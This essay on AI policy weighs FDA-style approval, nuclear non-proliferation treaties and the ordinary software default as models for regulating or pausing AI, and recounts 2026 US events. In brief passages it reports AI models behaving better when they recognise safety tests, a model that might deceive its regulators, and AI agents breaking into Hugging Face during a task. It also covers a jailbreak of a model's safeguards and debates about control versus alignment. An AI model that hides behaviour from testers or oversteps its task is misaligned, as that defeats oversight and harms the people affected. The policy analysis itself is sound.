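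Alexander argued that regulation fails predictably, by preventing good things along with bad ones. This would be a depressing way to treat AI if the worst it could do was produce more spam. But if AI might destroy the world, he thought people should perhaps put up with a regulator as obstructive as San Francisco's.

Regulators do not always err on the side of caution. In 1995 the FDA approved the opioid OxyContin with a label suggesting that its slow absorption would reduce abuse. The label was badly wrong, and the drug helped start an epidemic of addiction. A regulator can be slow and demanding about the harms it measures and still miss a harm it does not measure.

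Alexander himself also noted that an advanced AI system might deliberately deceive the regulator, or be so capable that it could cause a disaster from inside the test environment. If so, an approval process might delay a hundred harmless systems and fail to stop the dangerous one. His argument is therefore more convincing for dangers that tests can find, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, than for a model that deceives its testers.

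Matthew Barnett objected to the comparison with housing. San Francisco can stop construction within the city even if people keep building houses in Switzerland, but an AI ban meant to prevent extinction fails if somebody in Switzerland trains the dangerous model. Drug approval is also national, and it works tolerably well because a bad drug sold in one country mostly hurts people there.

Belrose feared that a pause would also slow safety research, because researchers would need government permission for experiments that might make models more capable. She compared this to the FDA's effect on medical research. A regulator could exempt some of this work, but it would have to decide which experiments were really about safety.

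Alexander did not take his argument as far as a permanent stop. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a better than even chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century. He was willing to consider a pause while governments set up a regulator, or a short one just before AI became dangerous. His figures are guesses, and several readers found the second one absurd. If the risk of going without AI were much lower, the same reasoning would support a much longer delay.

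### How AI models differ from drugs

The usual objection to an FDA for AI, made by the free-market think tank AEI, is that AI models are not drugs. This is true, but governments also inspect things other than drugs, such as bridges, so it is not much of a reason to exempt AI models from inspection.

A drug has a stated use, so the FDA can weigh the benefits of a blood pressure pill against its side effects. A general-purpose AI model may write a wedding speech, debug a program and give medical advice, so there is no single benefit to weigh. A risk that is acceptable when a company uses the model to find bugs in its own software may be unacceptable when a stranger uses it to find bugs in a hospital's.

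An approved drug stays the same even when doctors prescribe it for other purposes, as they do in about a fifth of American prescriptions. But developers can retrain an AI model, customers can connect it to new tools, and users can find abilities that the developer never noticed. A regulator would have to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new product.

AI has no obvious equivalent of a dose. Regulators might limit how many people use a model, how long it works unsupervised or what it can access, and a developer could raise these limits gradually, much as a drug company moves from a small trial to a large one. But a suitable trial population would be hard to find. Patients in a drug trial are fairly similar to later patients, and neither group is trying to use the drug to hurt strangers, whereas some users of an AI model are trying to use it that way. Unlike a drug, the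 model itself may also act differently in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models sometimes recognized safety tests as tests and behaved better when they did.

Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They focused on what they called approval regulation, in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government bases its permission on them. They thought a simple copy of this would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, harms could spread from one system or user to others, and several companies may build, adapt and deploy the same model. They also stressed that nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, whereas a drug reviewer can estimate a drug's risks from trial data.

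Carpenter and Ezell did not conclude that approval was hopeless. The FDA took decades to develop its methods, and they expected regulators to learn from weaker rules and from better tests. That is sensible if there is time to learn. People who want a pause would reply that the need for time is a reason to pause until those tests exist.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, drew a more favorable lesson in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It argued that the FDA gets most of its power from controlling entry to the market, and has much less once a product is on sale. This control also produces information, because companies must run expensive trials before they can sell a drug, and much of what doctors know about medicines comes from those trials. The institute thought AI regulators should ask for evidence both that products are safe and that they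 work.

This argument is strong even for someone who doubts that AI can be tested like a drug. Companies currently choose many of their own tests and decide what to publish. A regulator with control over releases could make them answer its questions, and would learn something even from inadequate answers.

Control over release would still come too late for some risks. An untested compound can hurt the people who handle it in the laboratory, but an unreleased AI system can also harm other companies. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a task for OpenAI itself, as Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* notes, so a rule about products would not have covered them. The better comparison is with the FDA's control over human trials, which begins years before a drug is sold. An AI regulator could require permission before a company trained a very large model or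 used it for its own research. But AI developers have no equivalent of animal testing that reliably shows what a larger model will do.

AI models are also developed much faster than drugs. If they took as long as drugs to reach approval, regulators would now be deciding on systems from 2016, two years before OpenAI published the first GPT. An approval process for AI would have to take weeks or months, and a test that short can't show what happens after years of use.

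### The American experiment of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Officials in the Trump administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, began discussing whether to vet new models. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026).

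The draft that followed asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). Participation was voluntary, unlike in drug approval, and one clause ruled out mandatory licensing. President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called it off that day, saying that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each spoken to him since the previous evening.

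He signed a weaker version on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency, which runs electronic spying, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were capable enough to be covered. The order again stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the scheme could leave gaps if big developers stayed out or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

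The FDA also gets 30 days for review before a human trial, but it can stop the trial. The order let the government review a model but not stop it, though officials soon found another way to do that.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later it received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models under export control law, which restricts sending sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

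The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and had used it to make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. The government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch.

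Officials let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. During the shutdown, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, and Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that this might help the company avoid further delays. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

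Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, retold the dispute as a parable in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He imagined an America with a large drug industry and no FDA. A company that has long called for stricter rules invents a cancer cure that is lethal at a slightly higher dose. At first, it restricts who can have the drug. The government sets up a voluntary safety check, which the company skips because it has done its own tests. A few patients end up in hospital. The company explains, correctly but tactlessly, that this is normal for a new drug and that millions will benefit. The government bans the drug indefinitely, without making clear whether it wants the company to make the drug safer or to apologize.

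The parable shows well how a country with no process can swing from hardly any control to far too much. It is less accurate about what happened. It makes the government look better than it should, because nobody had shown that the Fable jailbreak hurt anyone, and it is unfair to Anthropic, because the voluntary scheme did not exist yet and the government had helped to test the safeguards. Ball himself noted that nothing in the order was in operation yet.

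In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball argued that the voluntary order had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Until there was a standard, the answer to every request for a general release would be no. An approval system without a standard is hard to distinguish from an indefinite pause. Ball also argued that developers learn how to make models safe largely by watching people use them. Drug regulators have the same problem and deal with it through trials, which let a limited number of people use the product first. Anthropic did something roughly similar when it gave Mythos to selected partners before releasing Fable.

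Critics with quite different politics agreed that the improvised system for AI lacked procedural safeguards. Görgen, who worried about spy agencies taking over from civilian regulators, pointed out that the FDA consults the public on its rules and that companies can challenge its decisions in court. Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, called drug-style approval deeply flawed but thought the improvised system might be worse, because officials did not have to give public reasons or allow an appeal. Under drug law, the health secretary can suspend an approved drug at once if it is an imminent hazard but must then offer the company a quick hearing, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

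Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the drug comparison again on a podcast in October. He said a company has to do about $1 billion of work to convince the FDA, and that this was "the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. His figure is close to the median estimate for drugs, though that estimate includes the cost of failed drugs. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, could pay it. A small competitor probably couldn't, so a rule this expensive would need to exempt less capable models or it would leave the market to the largest companies. Hinton has put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a few decades at 10% to 20%, so he can accept a long delay.

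By early December there was a bill that would do roughly what he wanted. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent organizations would check the models. In drug approval, by contrast, companies run the trials and the FDA's own staff examine the data. Like drug approval, though, the scheme would not be a pause.

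Two other bills would also let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. That makes it the closest of the three to the FDA's control over human trials, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

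## What follows if AI is treated like nuclear weapons?

People who share Barnett's worry about models trained abroad often compare AI to nuclear weapons, which governments have tried to control by treaty. They argue that a technology able to kill millions of people at once leaves no room to learn from mistakes, and that rival states will not hold back alone because each fears the other will go ahead. They therefore want rivals to agree on limits and enforce them before the technology spreads. Governments could do this, they say, by controlling the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb requires, or the many thousands of advanced chips that a frontier model requires and that few companies can make.

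Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, called for an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and joint safety principles with China in Foreign Affairs in 2026, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

The same premises can lead to a race. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended acquiring advanced AI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The United States won the original race, but its scientists had joined largely to beat Nazi Germany, which never came close to building a bomb.

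### Two attempts at control

In 1946 only the United States had the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an official American study, proposed that an international authority control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

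The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviets would have had to admit inspectors and abandon their own program while the Americans still had their weapons and knew how to make more. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects several explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasize that the Soviets thought the plan would make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals will see an AI agreement the same way if it locks in one country's lead.

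Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but they must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

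The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward model for a pause, because it restrained the countries that were behind while the leaders kept building. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. An AI treaty on the same pattern would let American and Chinese companies keep improving their models and stop everyone else from catching up. That might be useful if the main danger is a terrorist group with a powerful model. If the danger comes from the most advanced systems, the treaty would not restrain the companies building them.

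Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree on the treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share a view of what stability would look like.

### Did the treaty work?

The Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, counts five recognized nuclear-armed states when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified and four more since (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea). It concludes that a treaty would not restrain AI either. The count is a little unfair, because Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, had probably built its first by 1967, before the treaty opened for signature. India, Pakistan and Israel also never joined the treaty, so North Korea is the only one of the four that had promised not to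 build a bomb.

In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty see today's total of nine as a major success by comparison. Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) treated the record as proof that agreements among many countries can make the world safer. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Some members have tried, including Iraq, which ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s. Inspectors found out how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

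The treaty's effect is the difference between nine and the number of nuclear powers there would have been without it. That second number is a counterfactual, so nobody can look it up. Five is a bad estimate, because several other countries were considering the bomb in the 1960s. Kennedy's figures are not much better. He forecast ten nuclear-armed states by 1970, but there were six at the end of that year, including Israel. The treaty had been in force only since March, so it can't explain much of the gap, although pressure during the negotiations may have helped keep the number down.

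The Free Beacon gives most of the credit to American power, arguing that most of America's allies did not build nuclear weapons because they believed the United States would defend them. This is plausible, but the effects of American protection and the treaty are hard to separate. South Korea began a secret weapons program in the early 1970s, when it doubted American protection. The United States pressed it to stop and to join the treaty, which it did in 1975. The United States had leverage because South Korea stood to lose its protection, and the treaty provided a specific commitment to ask for and inspectors to verify it.

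CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that quantitative studies of the treaty's effect have reached different results, and discusses whether that effect can be identified at all. It is hard to isolate because countries choose whether to join. Suppose ten out of 100 countries want the bomb. If those ten stay out and the other 90 join, no member will build a bomb even if the treaty does nothing. Researchers can compare countries with similar wealth, enemies and allies, but they can't observe how much each government privately wanted a bomb. Almost every country has now joined, so there are few outsiders left to compare with.

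The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow gives the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more credit. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), he argues that members are more likely to comply when few others have cheated than when cheating is widespread. He supports this with the history of Japan's deliberations about the bomb and with data on members' weapons programs. If he is right, an AI treaty would need to let members see early on that the others were complying.

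The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody knows how many states it kept from building them. Matching its record might also not be enough for AI. The four nuclear states beyond the five the treaty recognizes have not caused a catastrophe, partly because a government that uses the bomb can expect retaliation. But if the fear is that developers will lose control of an AI system, a single violator could cause a catastrophe.

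### What researchers use the comparison for

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear experience. She excluded works that made no recommendations, works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, and proposals to extend existing treaties and laws to particular uses of AI.

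Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** Toby Ord studied the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.
- **International security.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In their version, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its AI projects.
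- **International institutions.** Many authors discuss an "IAEA for AI", though most of them stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety rules.** Akash Wasil and colleagues borrowed a principle from nuclear safety regulation, under which developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance.

Hatz's main finding is that many uses of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons do not need the two to be very similar, though critics often say they are too different to compare. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states, and warnings about what is unlikely to work for AI, some of which come from the differences between the two. And because serious people once proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants, it is easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI.

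The finding partly reflects how she chose the works, since a paper that called the comparison useless and recommended nothing would not have met her criteria. Her point is still a good one, and it can be made more precise. Ord's warning depends on whether today's governments spy on each other as the Soviet Union spied on the United States, which they do, and not on whether a model resembles a bomb. The argument from past ambition is weaker. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report shows that an international monopoly is conceivable, but the one it proposed failed, so it is a poor reason to expect the next one to succeed.

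### Chips and fissile material

Plans to enforce a pause usually rely on chips, so they need the comparison to be closer.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is scarce | Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium takes specialized plants | One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML |
| How inspectors might find it | It is radioactive | Chips are not radioactive, but large data centers use a great deal of power |
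| How much is needed | About 25 kg of highly enriched uranium for a simple bomb, which changes little over time | Many thousands of chips for a frontier model, but fewer each year for the same ability |
| What it produces | Bombs, which have to be built one at a time | A model, which anyone who has the file can copy |

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no real equivalent of enriched uranium. They cite large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China and expect Chinese companies to make their own eventually. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. After five years it would take about 3,000, and inspectors would have far more buildings to watch. A limit on chips therefore gets weaker unless governments keep lowering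 it.

But nuclear controls have also failed at times. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls have still delayed many nuclear programs, and a temporary pause needs only delay. In 2023 Mauricio Baker, who studied how countries check nuclear agreements, thought that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. A treaty signed before those methods are ready would rest mostly on trust.

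Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that chips, like fissile material, are a finite physical input, but they think the important similarities end there. A country can run a power station without making bomb-grade material, but the same AI system that helps scientists design a drug might help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. However, they exaggerate how clearly civilian nuclear technology can be separated from military technology. They say that extracting plutonium from used fuel has no peaceful purpose, yet France does it to make new fuel for its power stations. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it to bomb grade, which is why governments have argued about Iran's for more than twenty years.

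Horowitz and Kahn argue more broadly that AI has many uses and becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, so there is no obvious point at which to forbid it, whereas even a crude bomb transforms a country's position. They grant that superintelligence might be an exception, but call it an ambiguous and unproven concept. People who want a pause mostly care about superintelligence. They could let businesses keep their existing models and limit only the training of more capable ones, although they would still have to choose where to set the limit.

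Private companies build most AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. Klyman and Piliero report that companies made 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments made two. This complicates a treaty, because the governments that sign it would have to make companies stop. But governments already license private nuclear plants, and the Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. The greater difficulty may be that governments want their own companies to beat foreign competitors.

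Gibbons criticizes the nuclear comparison but finds it useful for showing how much one person can decide alone. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions in the same way. She notes an important difference, which is that a released model does its damage later, when people misuse it, rather than directly as a nuclear weapon does. Rejecting much of the analogy does not commit her to going ahead at full speed, because she still thinks the US government needs time to deal with the threats.

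The most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI models can be copied. Klyman and Piliero explain that once a developer releases a model openly, almost nothing can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. According to the Free Beacon, it is already too late to limit AI that can hack, because Chinese hackers have used an openly available model against Taiwanese government websites. This is a strong argument against trying to recall those models, but also a reason to act earlier with the next ones. Governments can track and guard bombs after building them, but the best chance to control a dangerous AI model may come before anyone has trained it.

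Finally, critics say that Hiroshima convinced the world that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and that there is no such agreement about AI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, also disputes which nuclear danger AI resembles. It compares AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, arguing that AI's harms will spread in complicated ways through systems that people depend on. A treaty about one terrible event would fit that danger badly. But agreement about the danger is not enough either, since Baruch's plan failed even though he presented it only ten months after Hiroshima.

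Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what countries do with AI. For example, the United States and China could warn each other before large training runs, much as the American and Soviet navies agreed to give notice of dangerous maneuvers. Horowitz and Kahn prefer existing bodies that set standards, such as the FDA. So even critics of the nuclear comparison can end up supporting an approval system, though neither pair proposes a pause.

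### The nuclear freeze as a model

Some campaigners have modeled themselves on a protest movement rather than a treaty. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its partners included National Nurses United and the Women's March. The journalist Garrison Lovely had made the historical case for the slogan a month earlier in The Nation's *Freeze AI!*.

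The nuclear freeze movement began with Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher who published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups were already asking the United States to stop alone, but Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt if it applied to both countries, as Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The freeze would preserve the existing balance between the superpowers and open the way to deep cuts.

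She was right about the public. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983. Nearly a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that fall voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums. Politicians were less committed. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, and the following week Congress authorized money for a new nuclear missile, the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze in November. President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984, and the superpowers never signed a freeze.

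Historians disagree about how much the movement achieved. Wittner thinks it got what it wanted, because by the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and had cut their arsenals. He notes that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev often met Western campaigners and took some of their advice. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, found White House memos showing that officials took the movement very seriously and organized against it. He argues that it pushed Reagan to stop talking about winning a nuclear war. In his account, Reagan then took away its momentum with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield that let him promise safety from nuclear war without a freeze.

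Maar lists two historians, J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson, who argue that the movement had little influence. Others credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, sides with Maar but accepts that the House resolution did nothing substantive to restrain the buildup. Cortright ran a disarmament group during those years, so he has a personal stake. Stephanie Freeman's more recent history, described in the Wilson Center's *Dreams for a Decade*, credits both grassroots campaigners and the two leaders. In a favorable review, Thangam said her evidence ranged from "solid to more circumstantial".

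One episode shows why the credit is hard to divide. In 1981 Reagan offered not to deploy new medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. According to the History News Network, the State Department's Richard Burt told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from protesters' banners. The administration had adopted it to weaken the protesters, and many people thought the offer was meant to be refused. In 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty that went further. The campaigners supplied the idea, but the treaty seems very unlikely to have happened without Gorbachev.

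The nuclear freeze campaign is good evidence that a simple demand can frighten a government into changing its language, but weaker evidence that it can change policy. It is poor evidence that campaigners can win a pause, because this campaign didn't win one. Lovely concedes that its campaigners also had advantages, including a danger nobody could deny.

The nuclear freeze campaign also benefited from the rough equality of the two superpowers' arsenals, which Forsberg could offer to preserve. American companies lead in AI, so China might see a freeze now much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan. A freeze by the United States alone would have the opposite problem, because it could look like a concession to China. The Free Beacon makes this complaint about a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban the construction of additional AI computing power in the United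 States, calling it unilateral disarmament. Forsberg had changed the peace groups' demand to avoid that charge.

In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, published in the conservative magazine National Review on 1 December, Rothman (2026) attacked the use of the nuclear freeze as a model for AI. He described the people who want to freeze AI as its most dogmatic opponents and repeated the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the nuclear freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

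Opponents of a nuclear freeze had a serious strategic argument. The Soviet Union had already deployed new medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, and a freeze in 1982 would have left them there with no American equivalent. The United States deployed its own in 1983, which gave it something to trade, and the 1987 treaty eliminated both sets. An AI strategist might similarly want to build the most powerful model first and bargain afterwards. But inspectors could count the 2,692 missiles that the two countries destroyed under the treaty. If a government agreed to delete a dangerous model, no inspector could be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

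## What follows if AI is treated like ordinary software?

A copied model is a computer file, and companies release most computer files without asking permission. Elmore complains that AI companies can carry on until somebody proves their product too dangerous, and that fairly describes how American law treats nearly all software.

### How the software default works

A company needs no licence to sell a photo-editing app. It releases the app, waits for complaints and crash reports, and sends out small updates to fix the faults. If the app destroys a customer's wedding pictures, the terms of use probably offered it "as is" and limited compensation to the price paid. American courts usually enforce such terms, but are less willing to when someone has been physically hurt. The European Union is stricter. Under a directive that its members must apply from 9 December 2026, people injured by defective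 software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent.

Most legal rules that apply to software govern what people do with it. For example, a bank that uses a spreadsheet to reject loan applicants because of their race is breaking the law, but people don't treat this as a reason to require a licence for spreadsheets.

This default is reasonable when failures are small, visible, reversible and instructive. The photo app meets all four conditions. One customer loses some pictures, notices, restores them from a backup and sends a report that the programmers can use to fix the problem. Companies can also keep failures small by releasing updates to a few users first. If an update would harm one in 1,000 of an app's 10 million users, releasing it to everyone would harm 10,000 people, but releasing it to 1% of them first would harm about 100 before the company could stop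 the release.

Ordinary software sometimes does not meet these conditions. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. It withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Heartbleed, a flaw in a program that encrypts web traffic, went unnoticed for two years. Governments kept the default after both incidents because the damage was expensive but survivable.

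### The case for treating AI as normal

The fullest argument for extending this approach to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan repeated the comparison in a July 2026 interview (Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*), and his host objected that electricity seemed pretty abnormal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, the two had already explained that they meant people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies can be sorted into normal and abnormal ones.

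The argument for treating AI like ordinary software starts with the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws then adapt. Each stage takes time, so methods can improve quickly while organizations and laws change slowly. Electricity had no clear effect on productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5% of their working hours.

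Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They cite a tool that the medical records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

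Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of very capable systems by limiting their power. Suppose a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible steals them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Engineers can add monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. These control methods restrict a system from outside, whereas alignment changes the system itself so that it does what its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment useful but unreliable against misuse, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Spam filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud no matter who wrote the message.

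"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. It rejects nonproliferation, its term for policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI, such as development licences and bans on openly released models. The paper argues that the know-how is already widespread and that enforcement would have to become harsher as training gets cheaper. It also argues that if everyone depended on a few permitted models, a flaw in one of them would affect many products.

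This is a case against a pause, but not against all regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and safety rules for particular industries. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that, if they are wrong about the future, some of their remedies, including open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

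### A reply from people who expect the opposite

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious institutions, even though the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI is adopted. While hospitals hesitated over sepsis software, individual doctors started asking ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

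Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that figures like this don't show how people use the tools. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. This is a good answer about doctors, but it doesn't address the rest of the objection, which is that the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, along with governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model in its own research without first persuading an outside customer, such as a hospital board, to adopt it.

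The AI Futures Project also doubts that control can work for long. Good passwords protect people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore check the loyalty of their staff as well as the security of their computers. The group thinks control is valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but that much more capable systems will have to be aligned because nobody will be able to contain them.

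Both objections stem from a disagreement about self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start a cycle of improving itself that would make today's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that the main obstacles lie outside the system, in laws, organizations and the slow process of learning from the real world, so a better design would not remove them. They said the project's reply mostly did not address their argument, and they declined to answer it point by point. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. That concession matters more now that Amodei says AI is starting to build its successors.

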